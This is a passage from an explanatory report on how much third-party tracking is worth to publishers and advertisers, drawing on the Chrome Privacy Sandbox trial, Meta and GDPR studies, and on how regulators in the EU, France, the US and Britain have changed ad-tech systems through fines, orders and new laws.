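Leysen and colleagues found that a company could discard a larger share of long histories than of short ones. But the share still varied widely among people with equally long histories, perhaps because varied or changing tastes take more data to capture. A fixed limit of 90 days or 500 actions would therefore reduce accuracy far more for some people than for others. Most people may not mind this in advertising, where a less accurate prediction mainly means a less relevant advert. A per-user test makes more sense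 for services where a bad prediction harms the person.

### Why film ratings are a weak guide to adverts

A recommender system can work well if it puts films in the right order, but an ad auction also needs accurate probabilities to set the bids. If a model halves all its estimates for Anna, the bicycle shop's advert still ranks above the insurer's, but the shop bids 2 cents instead of 4. In the MovieLens test, matrix factorisation kept its ranking with one rating per person, but its numerical error grew by 7%, and that kind of loss would matter in an auction.

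Clicks are also much rarer than film ratings. Sebbar, Odic and colleagues (2025), in *CriteoPrivateAds*, treat one click per 100 to 1,000 impressions as typical. Their dataset contains 100 million impressions from Criteo, a French advertising company known for retargeting. It has about 140 inputs for predicting a click or purchase, of which about 80 describe what the person did across different websites. Without third-party cookies or a substitute, those 80 would be unavailable. The count alone does not show how much less accurate the predictions would be, and Sebbar and colleagues released the data partly so that others could measure this.

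They also rank the obstacles to accurate prediction in Google's Protected Audience, the auction inside the browser. The worst obstacle was that the system scored the page and the person separately, so a model could not learn how the two interact. Next came a limit of 12 bits on the information about the person, which allows 4,096 possible descriptions. The random noise mattered least, because it replaced the description only about once in a hundred times. Noise that rare also gave people little protection, since it corresponds to ε of about 12.9, which lets one person's data make a result up to 400,000 times as likely.

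### What a cookie earns a publisher

Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti (2019), in *Online Tracking and Publishers’ Revenues*, analysed millions of adverts that one large media company sold on its 60 websites during a week in May 2016. Adverts cost an average of $1.18 per thousand impressions for viewers with a cookie and $0.74 for those without. Much of that gap had causes other than the cookie. For example, people without cookies were more likely to use Safari or a phone, and advertisers may pay less for such viewers anyway.

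The researchers therefore estimated each viewer's probability of having a cookie from their device, location and other details, and gave more weight to viewers whose cookie status was unexpected. This made the two groups comparable, as long as the data covered everything relevant. The gap shrank to $1.02 against $0.93, or about 9%. The often-quoted 4% figure comes from a second calculation that uses the logarithm of revenue, which gives expensive adverts less influence. The 9% figure is probably the better guide to a publisher's total income.

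Google got a far larger figure from an experiment. Ravichandran and Korula (2019), in *Effect of disabling third-party cookies on publisher revenue*, switched off personalised data for a small, randomly chosen share of users for 96 days. Among the 500 publishers that earned the most through Google's system, revenue from those users fell by 52% on average and by 64% for the median publisher. For news publishers, the average fall was 62%. Because users were chosen at random, the experiment didn't need the adjustments that Marotta and colleagues made, and it covered many more publishers. But Google had an interest in showing that cookies were valuable.

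Ravichandran and Korula noted that their result agreed with a study by Johnson, Shriver and Du, which also found a 52% fall among people who opted out of behavioural advertising. The match is partly a coincidence. Laub, Miller and Skiera (2023), in *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers*, explain that the second figure is the fall in the price advertisers paid, not in the amount publishers received. People who opt out are also a small, self-selected group.

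Laub and colleagues separated the value of recognising a user from the value of knowing their browsing history. Using 42 million impressions on 111 publishers' websites in Europe, they found that most of the value to publishers came from the user identifier and very little from the browsing history. This suggests that publishers could give up the more intrusive part of tracking at little cost. However, a bidder can use an identifier to look up its own records, so some of the identifier's value may come from histories that the researchers could not see.

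### The 2024 trial of life without cookies

When Google still planned to remove third-party cookies from Chrome, it set up a trial supervised by Britain's competition authority. Chrome randomly assigned browsers to keep third-party cookies, to use the Privacy Sandbox tools instead, or to have neither. Advertising companies then measured the effects on their own business.

Google (2024) reported that without cookies or the Sandbox, publishers' automated advertising revenue fell by 34% on Ad Manager, its system for larger publishers, and by 21% on AdSense. With the Sandbox, the losses were 20% and 18%. *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?* (Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi, 2025) studied more than 200 million impressions from over 5,000 publishers and found a similar loss of 29.1% without cookies. But the Sandbox recovered only 4.2% of the lost revenue, leaving a loss of 27.9%.

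The difference probably comes mostly from what each could observe. Google counted revenue that passed through its own systems, which supported the new tools, while Gu and colleagues had the publishers' income from all sellers. A single seller's figures can be misleading because losing cookies may also change which adverts go through that seller. The Sandbox also slowed adverts down, and 2.9% fewer appeared.

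Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?* puts the loss at about 35%, and at 66% in the European Union. According to MediaCat's *Study*, the 35% figure covers only impressions where a cookie would have been available, while the 29.1% figure covers all impressions. The Center for Industry Self-Regulation helped fund the research, and the data came from Raptive, which manages advertising for independent websites. Both organisations have ties to the industry, though this does not invalidate a randomised trial.

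Digiday reports a worse result from Criteo's own test, which found that publishers would lose 60% of their revenue if the Sandbox replaced cookies. Criteo depends heavily on retargeting, and the CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) found that such businesses appeared to suffer more than others. From the sellers' combined results, the CMA estimated that publishers' revenue per impression fell by around 30%, even with the Sandbox.

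The loss would not have fallen equally on everyone. Criteo's *Privacy Sandbox Testing Results Show Shortfalls to Meet CMA Requirements* reports that Google Ad Manager's share of Criteo's spending rose from 23% to 83% on browsers that used the Sandbox. Criteo competes with Google, so its account is not neutral. But the CMA also found some evidence that advertising on Google's own services would suffer less than advertising on other companies' websites. Search was less affected than YouTube, whose losses were within the range for independent sites.

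### What outside data is worth to an advertiser

Advertisers care about the cost of each new customer. In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. They compared adverts that Meta showed to people likely to buy with adverts it showed to people likely to click. Meta used purchase reports from advertisers' own websites and apps to predict who would buy, but it can predict clicks without this outside data.

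Wernerfelt and colleagues estimate that the median cost of winning an additional customer was $38.16 with the outside data and would rise by 31%, to $49.93, without it. At those costs, a $10,000 budget would win 200 customers without the data instead of 262. An earlier version of the paper, *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta*, put the rise at 37%, as did Wernerfelt's presentation at the FTC's workshop. Small advertisers lost more than large ones, which supports the industry's argument about small firms. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, the adverts aimed at buyers also won more long-term customers per dollar.

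One of the four researchers works at Meta. The adverts aimed at clickers also only approximate what Meta would do if it lost the data permanently, because its engineers would look for a better alternative.

The loss from Apple's tracking prompt was closer to permanent. *Privacy Regulation and Targeted Advertising* (2024) compares Facebook adverts aimed at buyers with those aimed at clickers, before and after Apple's change. Click-through rates on the adverts aimed at buyers fell by 37.1% relative to the others. This is good evidence that those adverts became less relevant, but it does not measure the effect on sales.

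The Chrome trial shows how different the two can be. Johnson's *The Economics of PEAT* presents results for more than 2,000 advertisers that used retargeting.

| Change compared with cookies | No cookies, no Sandbox | No cookies, with Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the adverts | –88.3% | –47.4% |
| Purchases and sign-ups that followed a click | –89.0% | –50.2% |
| All purchases and sign-ups | –4.4% | –3.6% |

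The last row measures the effect on the whole business because it includes people who would have bought without seeing an advert, but it is also the least precise. An advertiser who relied on attribution might think that losing cookies had eliminated 89% of the sales its adverts produced, without knowing how many of those buyers came back anyway. The Sandbox recovered nearly half the lost clicks for these advertisers but very little of publishers' revenue, partly because Protected Audience was designed for retargeting and few other advertisers used it.

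### One person without a cookie, or everyone

The main estimates differ in who lost tracking as well as in what the researchers measured.

| Source | Who lost tracking | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marotta and colleagues | The 9% of viewers without a cookie at one company | Publisher's revenue per advert | 4% or 9% higher with a cookie |
| Johnson, Shriver and Du | People who opted out | Price advertisers paid | 52% lower |
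| Ravichandran and Korula | A small random share of users | Revenue of 500 large publishers | 52% lower |
| Gu and colleagues | A small random share of Chrome users | Revenue of over 5,000 publishers | 29.1% lower |
| Wernerfelt and colleagues | Selected adverts on Meta | Advertiser's cost per additional customer | 31% higher |
| *Privacy Regulation and Targeted Advertising* | iPhone users who refused tracking | Clicks on adverts aimed at buyers | 37.1% lower |

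In every publisher study, most users kept their cookies, so advertisers could shift their spending from users without cookies to users who still had them. A law that removed cookies for everyone would take away that alternative.

In an invented example, advertisers spend €100 a month to reach a newspaper's 100 readers, or €1 per reader. Anna blocks cookies, and advertisers move half of what they spent on her to the other readers. An experiment comparing Anna's 50 cents with the roughly €1 spent on each of the others would show a 50% loss, even though the newspaper still earns €100.

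| Who has no cookie | What advertisers do | Newspaper's revenue | Revenue per reader without a cookie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Move 50 cents to the other readers | €100 | €0.50 |
| All 100 readers | Keep spending as before | €100 | €1.00 |
| All 100 readers | Move €20 to search adverts | €80 | €0.80 |
| All 100 readers | Move €60 to platforms with their own data | €40 | €0.40 |

The experiment's 50% could therefore be much too high or somewhat too low as a forecast of a ban's effect. Advertisers may lose money even when the newspaper does not. For example, if €100 of advertising used to bring them ten sales and now brings eight, they bear the cost of the change in the second row of the table.

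Some evidence suggests that small experiments overstate publishers' losses. Quartz reports that Raptive earned 60% less from Safari users than from users with cookies, partly because some advertisers do not bid for Safari users at all. These advertisers would have less reason to ignore people without cookies if nobody had them. Similarly, Johnson told AdExchanger that if Google removed cookies for everyone, more advertisers would adopt the Sandbox and publishers would benefit.

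The CMA saw a related problem in one version of the Chrome trial. A company bidding without cookies might compete against rivals that still had them, which could exaggerate its losses. Another version hid cookies from all bidders, which largely solved the problem within each auction. But that version covered only 1% of traffic, so advertisers could still move their budgets to the other 99%.

Other effects work in the opposite direction. Ravichandran and Korula warn that advertisers who get poorer results may cut their spending or move it elsewhere, which their experiment could not capture. Platforms with large stores of their own data are the most likely to receive any money that moves. No experiment has removed tracking for everyone while keeping a comparison group, and it is hard to see how one could. Apple's change came closest, but advertisers could still turn to Android users. The trials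 are therefore firm evidence of how much publishers earn from an untracked user today, but only a rough guide to the effects of a ban on tracking.

### What contextual adverts and guesswork can replace

The groups without cookies offer the nearest large-scale test of contextual advertising. In Google's 2019 experiment, they saw only non-personalised adverts, such as contextual ones, and brought publishers about half the usual revenue. In the 2024 experiment, they brought in about 70%, but the two results are not directly comparable because publishers in 2024 could still use data from their own sites and other identifiers. Neither experiment compared profiles with newer contextual systems that use language models to interpret a whole article. If those systems work better than keyword matching, publishers could lose less revenue by switching to contextual advertising.

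Companies also infer missing data. In *ID bridging*, a company uses other signals, such as an internet address, to guess that a browser without a cookie belongs to someone it already knows. Retargeting should be impossible without cookies or the Sandbox, but Johnson found that advertisers still kept almost 12% of their clicks, and attributes this to ID bridging. The effect faded over the following weeks as the old records became less useful.

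ID bridging makes the economic figures harder to interpret. It recognises people whose browsers no longer identify them, which reduces the revenue publishers lose when cookies disappear. If publishers' income held up after a ban on cookies, the reason might be that profiles were worth little to them, or that companies had found another way to build the same profiles.

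## Do regulators change how ad systems are built?

A ban on tracking cookies would achieve little if companies rebuilt the same profiles by inference, so the effect of regulation depends largely on whether regulators can make companies change their systems. A fine can lead a company to do that, or only to add a new banner and lengthen its privacy policy while its servers record as much as before. Regulators usually publish the conduct and the penalty, but it is much harder to find out what the company's systems did afterwards.

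### Google's location records

On 21 September 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), Google's lead regulator in the EU, fined the company €403 million over its handling of location data between May 2018 and February 2020. The case covered three features. Location History mapped where people had been with their phones. Web & App Activity, a Google account setting, recorded searches and browsing. Location Accuracy, part of Android, helps a phone work out its position.

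The DPC found that Google had processed location data unlawfully and unfairly through Location History and Web & App Activity, and had kept it for too long (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google hit with €403 million GDPR fine over location tracking*). It also found that Google had not been transparent about any of the three features. The regulator said people could have been unaware that Google used their location to influence them with adverts or to infer their interests. Google has six months to make the processing comply with the law.

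Google replied that the case concerned "historical policies that have since been updated" (Fortune, *Google fined €403 million by EU over location data privacy violations*, 2026). Rijo (2026), in *Ireland fines Google €403m over location data flagged in 2018*, lists the updates. Since 2019, users have been able to have their records deleted automatically after 3, 18 or 36 months, and Google has added controls over the use of location in advertising. It also moved Timeline, the map of a person's past movements, from its own servers to the phone, and cut the default storage period from 18 months to three. This was a change to the system's design, of the kind privacy engineers ask for.

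The fine came too late to have caused the change. Consumer groups in seven countries had complained in November 2018, and the Data Protection Commission (2020) cited such complaints when it opened its inquiry in February 2020. By then Google had already begun making changes. It was also under pressure in America, where forty state attorneys general obtained a $391.5 million settlement over location tracking (Privacy Laws & Business, *News in Brief*). The complaints and investigations may well have pushed Google to act before any of them ended, but nobody outside the company can say which mattered most.

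The finding on storage matters most for advertising. Google estimates how many people visit a shop after seeing its advert by observing signed-in users who have Location History switched on, then extrapolating to everyone else. Keeping location records for less time leaves Google less data to extrapolate from. The DPC said it would publish its full decision later, and advertisers will need its reasoning to know how short the storage period must be.

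### Political adverts on Facebook

Three days after the Google fine, Berlin's data protection authority found that four German parties (the CDU, the SPD, the Greens and the Left) had broken the GDPR in the 2021 election campaign by aiming Facebook adverts at people according to their political interests. Rijo (2026), in *Berlin finds CDU, SPD, Greens and Left broke GDPR with Facebook targeting*, reports that the authority neither fined the parties nor banned the practice. noyb, which had filed the complaints in March 2023, says the authority reprimanded the parties because they had no legal ground for the targeting, such as consent. noyb has released only the first page of each letter, so the authority's reasoning is not public. A case against the far-right AfD is still open after the party lost a court fight over the authority's powers to investigate.

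By the time of these decisions, the practice had largely ended for other reasons. Meta removed political beliefs from its targeting options in 2022. An EU regulation on political advertising, which began to apply in October 2025, bans profiling people by sensitive data for political adverts and requires explicit consent for other targeting. Meta and Google stopped selling political adverts in the EU rather than comply. A specific rule with a start date therefore changed the platforms' systems more than decisions about five-year-old breaches of a general rule did, although parties also lost a cheap way to reach voters without profiling them.

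The Berlin findings still matter to ordinary advertisers. Facebook had inferred the voters' political interests, but the authority held the parties responsible for using those inferences. An insurer that targets people based on an inferred illness could face the same argument.

### Why so few decisions concern design

The 2018 complaint against Google cited Article 25 of the GDPR, the duty of privacy by design, but the infringements the DPC announced eight years later do not include it. Ireland has imposed large fines under Article 25, but they concerned who could see or copy a profile, not how a platform uses profiles to select adverts. The decision register *EU Regulation 2016/679* lists a €265 million fine in 2022 for Facebook's failure to design its search and contact tools to prevent mass copying of users' data. In 2023 the DPC fined TikTok €345 million, partly for making children's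 accounts public by default.

Rulings on data minimisation in advertising are about as scarce. The most important, C-446/21, came from a private lawsuit by Max Schrems, not from a regulator. The storage finding against Google is close to a minimisation ruling, since it limits how long data may be kept. By comparison, *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) cites 833 EU fines for processing data without a sufficient legal basis, totalling just over €3 billion by March 2026. Those fines cover every industry, but they show where regulators have put their effort.

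Regulators understandably prefer to pursue missing consent rather than excessive use of data. An inspector can prove that consent was missing with a screenshot and a log of network traffic, as the CNIL did with Fnac's app. To prove that Meta needs fewer than 5,000 past actions per person, a regulator would have to test the model with shorter histories, which requires access to the model and people who can run it. If a regulator finds that the company had no legal ground for using the data, it also doesn't need to decide whether the company used too much.

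But what the company has to change depends on which rule it is accused of breaking. It can often fix a fault in consent by rewriting a screen, and then go on collecting the same data on the same servers from everyone who clicks "accept". If it is found to have broken the rule on data minimisation, it has to shorten, filter or stop the data flow itself.

### Tracking before and after the GDPR

Researchers can measure some of what changed by counting *trackers*, pieces of outside code on a website that collect data about visitors. In *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024) followed 294 publishers from May 2017 to December 2019 and compared those subject to the GDPR with those that were not. This method, called difference-in-differences, uses the second group to estimate how the first would have changed without the law.

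In an invented example, publishers outside the GDPR go from 20 trackers to 30, and publishers under it go from 20 to 26. If the European publishers would otherwise also have reached 30, the law reduced their number by four, even though it rose by six. The actual study found much the same pattern: tracking grew in both groups, but more slowly under the GDPR, which cut the number by about four trackers per publisher, or 14.79%. A summary by HEC Paris, where Miller teaches, gives the reduction as a fifth.

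The reduction came mainly from trackers that collect and share personal data, but advertising trackers hardly declined. Earlier studies that Miller and colleagues review found a drop in the first months, then a rebound. The law seems to have removed outside code that publishers could do without and left most of the code that earned them money. The comparison may somewhat understate the effect, because publishers outside Europe also had to follow the GDPR for their European visitors.

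France is a test of enforcement as well as of law. The CNIL published new cookie rules in October 2020, gave websites until the end of March 2021 to comply, and then started checking. It ordered 94 organisations to change their practices, and its eight sanctions for cookie breaches between 2020 and 2022 totalled €421 million, most of it from Google, Facebook and Amazon. The CNIL's *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023) tracked how many third-party cookies the 1,000 most popular websites in France set before visitors made any choice during this campaign.

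| Share of the 1,000 websites | January 2021 | August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting more than six third-party cookies | 24% | 12% |
| Setting none | 20% | 29% |

This is better evidence than a count of banners because it records what the sites did. But it is a regulator's assessment of its own campaign, has no comparison group, and does not cover what happens after the visitor clicks. In the CNIL's June 2022 survey, 59% of people said they accepted cookies.

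### What fines did to cookie banners

At the end of 2021, the CNIL fined Google and Facebook for making it harder to refuse cookies than to accept them. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, studied what other websites did next. They replayed archived copies of 11,364 European sites from 2018 to 2024 and used software to look for accept and refuse buttons. Among the 2,479 sites that showed a banner throughout, the share that offered both rose from 2.94% to 30.66%.

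In France, the number of sites with a reject button jumped by 16% in March 2022, soon after the fines, and by a further 22% by September, after Google announced a new banner. The researchers saw no such jump after the CNIL published its recommendation in 2020, or when the grace period ended in 2021. French publishers apparently responded more to two very large fines than to the guidance explaining the rule.

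Across countries the pattern is less clear. Reject buttons were more common where the authority had brought more cookie cases (a correlation of 0.42), and the link with published guidance was stronger (0.62). Squaring these correlations suggests that cases could account for about 18% of the variation between countries and guidance for about 38%. Slovakia, with no recorded cases and no guidance, reached 43% in 2024, while Poland had only 20%. A country that cares about privacy may also produce both an active regulator and careful publishers, so the correlations cannot establish that regulators caused the difference.

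Complaints also got websites to change their banners. In May 2021 noyb wrote to 500 websites that used OneTrust's banner software, and 42% had fixed their banners by August. The suppliers of such software did little on their own. Dimova and colleagues found no sign that any large supplier had moved all its customers to lawful designs after the French fines, although a single change to the default settings could have reached thousands of sites.

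The archives miss about half of all banners, and one of the researchers works at the CNIL. A more important limit is that a reject button is part of the interface, not the tracking system behind it. Some fixes also don't last. The CNIL ordered Vanity Fair's French publisher to comply in 2021 and closed the case in 2022, but fined the company in November 2025. The CNIL also penalised Google again in September 2025. EDPB's *French SA* records a €325 million fine and an injunction over cookies set without valid consent and adverts placed between people's emails.

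### The same websites seen from ten countries

Yu and colleagues opened the same globally popular websites from servers in ten countries, without clicking on any banner, and counted connections to trackers. On the 420 sites that loaded everywhere, visits from Germany and Spain produced an average of 4.8 tracker connections per site, compared with 9.7 elsewhere. The average was lowest in Germany, at 4.2, and highest in California, at 11.7.

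A gap between opt-out California and opt-in Europe is to be expected, but opt-in laws alone do not seem to be enough to limit tracking. South Korea also requires consent in advance, yet 76% of popular Korean sites connected to a tracker and fewer than 2% showed a consent banner. Brazil, India, Singapore and South Africa have opt-in rules with little enforcement, and people browsing from those countries encountered more tracking than Europeans did. Because the data cover a single point in time, other differences between the countries could explain part of the gap.

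Much of the reduction in tracking in Europe also depends on people not clicking "accept". On a sample of 36 sites opened from Germany, leaving the banner unanswered reduced tracker connections by 48.5% compared with accepting, so accepting would roughly double them. If those 36 sites were typical, the German average of 4.2 would rise to about 8, close to the 9.7 outside Europe.

All these studies count only the tracking that is visible in a browser. If a shop removes Meta's pixel and sends its sales data from its own server instead, the researchers record less tracking even though Meta receives much the same data.

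### The FTC's orders: bans and deleted models

The US has no general federal privacy law, so the FTC relies mainly on its power to stop unfair and deceptive practices. It usually cannot fine a company for a first offence, but it can negotiate an order that forbids a practice, with penalties if the company breaks the order. Some of these orders change a company's systems more than a large European fine does.

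In January 2024, the FTC settled with InMarket, a marketing company that collected people's movements through its own shopping apps and through code in hundreds of other apps. InMarket sorted people into nearly 2,000 audiences for advertisers, including "Christian church goers", and kept the data for five years. The order bars it from selling precise location data or any product that targets people by their visits to sensitive places. InMarket also had to delete the location data it had collected and the products made from it, unless it obtained people's consent or de-identified the data. The data broker X-Mode accepted a similar order the same month.

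Unlike consent banners, these orders end or reshape a line of business. But each order binds only one company, and others continued the trade, as the later cases against Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics show. Gravy settled with the FTC in December 2024. About a month later, before deletion could protect anyone, the theft of its location data came to light.

The FTC's most unusual remedy is to order a company to delete a model. The reasoning is that a company still profits from data it had no right to use if it deletes the data but keeps the model trained on them. In 2021, the FTC made Everalbum, a photo-storage app, delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. In 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million and had to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app collected from children without their parents' permission.

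Ordering advertising companies to delete models trained on unlawfully obtained data would answer an otherwise unanswered objection to consent, that withdrawing it leaves a trained model unchanged. It would also be a far stronger deterrent than a fine for a company that earns its money from accurate predictions. But it would be difficult to apply to a system like Meta's. If one training example in a thousand came from an app without valid consent, deleting the whole model would also punish the company for the 999 lawful examples. Retraining without the unlawful data is fairer, but the company must know which data went into which model, and Meta's largest advertising model also trains hundreds of smaller ones. A court might reasonably order the retraining and let the company use the old model until the new one is ready. The FTC would still depend largely on the company's own report that it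 had finished.

### Flo: the newspaper, the regulator and the jury

Flo, an app for tracking periods and pregnancies, promised users that their health data would stay private. But it sent Facebook, Google and others a message whenever a user took certain actions in the app, and the names Flo chose for these events revealed what the user had done, such as selecting a week of pregnancy.

Flo stopped sending the data to Facebook in February 2019, within days of a report in The Wall Street Journal. Flo's 2021 settlement with the FTC carried no fine, but required the company to get consent before sharing health data and to tell the recipients to destroy what they had received. Users then sued. Google agreed to pay $48 million and Flo $8 million, and in August 2025 a jury found that Meta had violated California's 1967 wiretapping law, a verdict Meta disputes.

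Here the system changed before the legal outcome, as with Google's location records. The jury's verdict may have the widest effect of the three, because it concerned the company that received the data. An app developer can remove Meta's code in a day, but liability gives Meta a reason to block such events from every app.

### California: opt-outs that work, and one request for all brokers

California's recent cases concern how companies let people opt out. The California Privacy Protection Agency fined Honda $632,500 in March 2025. Honda made people who wanted to opt out of the sale of their data supply details such as their name, address, email and phone number, although it needed much less to find them. Its cookie tool also required two steps to refuse cookies but only one to accept them. Honda agreed to simplify the process and consult a specialist in interface design. The remedy therefore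 changed Honda's opt-out tools, but not the advertising behind them.

The state's attorney general found that Healthline, a health information website, kept sharing data with advertisers after visitors had opted out, including the titles of articles that suggested the reader had just received a diagnosis. Healthline paid $1.55 million in July 2025 and may no longer share such titles. The case rested partly on purpose limitation. Readers would not expect a site to tell advertisers about an illness, whatever its privacy policy disclosed, so an opt-out button alone could not make the practice lawful.

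Yu and colleagues list later actions against Disney, which paid $2.75 million for not properly honouring opt-outs, and against PlayOn Sports and Ford. These continuing cases suggest that some other companies have not changed their practices in response to earlier enforcement. An audit by the research firm webXray, described in PYMNTS's *Study Finds Widespread Non-Compliance With California Privacy Law by Websites* (2026), suggests the same and is consistent with the earlier tests of Californian opt-outs.

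California has also changed how residents ask data brokers to delete their records. Until 2026, they had to find each broker and write to it. Since January, a single request through a state website has covered every registered broker, more than 500 companies. From 1 August 2026, brokers must collect new requests at least every 45 days, delete the matching records and keep deleting any they acquire later. The fine is $200 per request for each day of delay, so ignoring 1,000 requests for 30 days could cost $6 million.

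The state sends brokers hashed email addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers to match against their files, the same technique advertisers use to find customers. Matching will miss any record whose identifiers the resident did not supply. The duty to delete also excludes data that a company gathers from its own users, so Google and Meta can keep that data.

### Maryland's minimisation rule

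Maryland's privacy law took effect in October 2025 and has applied to companies' processing since April 2026. It lets a company collect only personal data that are "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide a specific product or service the person has asked for. California also requires minimisation, but measures it against the purpose for which the company collected the data and what people would reasonably expect.

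| | California | Maryland |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting ordinary data | Must be proportionate to the company's purpose | Must be proportionate to what the person asked for |
| Selling sensitive data | Allowed until the person objects | Forbidden |
| Using teenagers' data for targeted adverts | Sharing data needs consent below the age of 16 | Forbidden below 18, if the company knew or should have known the age |

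The difference matters because a company chooses its own purposes for collecting data. A torch app that lists "personalised advertising" as a purpose could argue that it needs a phone's location. In Maryland, it would have to show that it needs the location to provide the torch.

Yet the same law gives people a right to opt out of targeted advertising, which would be pointless if companies could never collect data for it. Advertisers can argue that a company may also use data lawfully collected for a purchase to target adverts, provided it disclosed this. Privacy advocates can reply that this reading would leave the rule with little effect. A court will probably have to decide between the two. Under the stricter reading, a shop could keep Anna's order but not a record of the pages she looked at, and nobody would need to click anything. The ban on selling sensitive data is clearer, and a regulator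 can check compliance without deciding which data is necessary.

No study has yet measured whether a rule like Maryland's reduces tracking more than an opt-out does. Yu and colleagues' comparison supports strong defaults with strong enforcement, but the European rules they studied rely on consent.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is rewriting some of these rules while regulators are still applying them to conduct from 2018. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus*, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Its *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents the changes as a simplification. Before the changes can become law, the European Parliament must adopt its own position, and the two institutions must then agree on a final text.

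Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that under the Council's version, websites would still need consent for most cookies, but not for a closed list of six purposes. These include counting a site's audience, measuring contextual adverts, and limiting how often someone sees the same advert.

The exemption could affect how publishers build their pages. At present, a site that shows only contextual adverts may still need a banner, so it annoys readers with a consent request without earning income from profiling them. Under the exemption, a newspaper that needed cookies for nothing else could drop its banner, while a competitor that tracks its readers would have to keep one. The benefit depends on a narrow reading of "contextual". If a video platform could use the label for adverts chosen by estimating a viewer's state of mind, the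 exemption would cover some of the most troubling cases.

A site that gets a refusal would have to wait four months before asking again, rather than the six months the Commission had proposed. Someone who refuses on 20 regularly visited sites could still see as many as 60 banners a year in one browser, and clearing the cookies might also erase the record of the refusal.

The Commission also wanted to move the cookie rules into the GDPR and require websites to honour a consent signal from the browser. The Council's text deletes both articles. This favours the industry, since IAB Europe opposes a browser-level setting, but it makes the most effective remedy for repeated banners less likely. Leaving cookies outside the GDPR does have an advantage for enforcement, because the older cookie rules let the CNIL act alone, whereas GDPR cases against Google and Meta go to Ireland. Newman (2026), in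 *EU privacy rules spur platforms’ behavior changes on cookies, CNIL official says*, reports that a senior CNIL official believes European rules have produced tangible changes in companies' consent practices. The best evidence for that view is the French fines, which were imposed under the older cookie rules.

Two other changes may matter more for machine learning. In one, the Council would adopt a "relative" definition of personal data, so that the same record could be personal for a company able to identify the person but not for one that can't. Supporters can point to a September 2025 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice that took a similar approach, and a firm that cannot identify anyone does pose less risk. noyb warned that the Commission's original version could let advertising companies and data brokers, which mostly work with random numbers instead of names, escape much of the GDPR.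 The warning is serious because an ad exchange can follow "visitor 58213" from a page about diabetes to a page about insurance without knowing the visitor's name. How far the warning applies will depend on the final wording and on a new article about pseudonymised data.

The second change would let companies process personal data for AI training on the ground of legitimate interest. It appears in a Council working text that noyb published on the day of the Google fine. According to Rijo, that September draft removed the unconditional right to object that the Commission had proposed. Supporters of such a clause want European developers to be able to train models without asking millions of people individually. Critics object that people would lose their say over data they never meant for that use.

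Neither group was thinking mainly of adverts, but a model that predicts clicks is also AI. A platform could argue that it needs Anna's consent to choose adverts for her, but not to train a model on her behaviour that it then uses to target other people. The argument might fail, since the Court held in C-252/21 that users of a free social network do not expect such uses without their consent. It also would not help a company in Fnac's position, because separate rules require permission to read data from a phone. Parliament could settle the matter by excluding advertising models from the clause. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package, and noyb says 248 of those from the centre-right EPP, the largest group, would weaken privacy.

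### The Digital Fairness Act and Britain's low-risk adverts

The Commission's proposal for a Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, is at an even earlier stage. It too needs the agreement of Parliament and the Council, and companies have no duties under it yet. On 10 November, *Bei Online-Werbung versagt die europäische Tech-Regulierung* (Dachwitz, 2026) reported that the Commission's study of online advertising also found harm to advertisers and publishers.

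The proposal leaves most tracking to existing law, which comes close to what IAB Europe had asked for. Supporters of limited regulation can argue that more rules would add little while regulators take eight years to apply the existing ones. EDRi and Dachwitz want rules that do not leave users to protect themselves. The record in France supports part of each argument. Websites changed when a regulator enforced existing law with large fines, but they mostly changed what they asked users.

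Britain is trying a narrower approach. A law passed in June 2025 exempts some low-risk cookies from consent, such as those a site uses for its own statistics, and lets ministers add other exemptions. The following month, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, consulted on which kinds of advertising pose so little risk that it should not enforce the consent rule against them. It was considering functions such as showing contextual adverts, limiting how often someone sees the same advert, and detecting fraud. Adverts based on extensive profiling would still need consent.

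Unlike fines, the British and EU plans would make less intrusive ad systems easier to run. A publisher that avoids profiles would not need a consent banner or risk a penalty. Whether that is enough depends on how much revenue the publisher expects to lose. One that expects to lose 30% without tracking is unlikely to give it up just to remove a banner.
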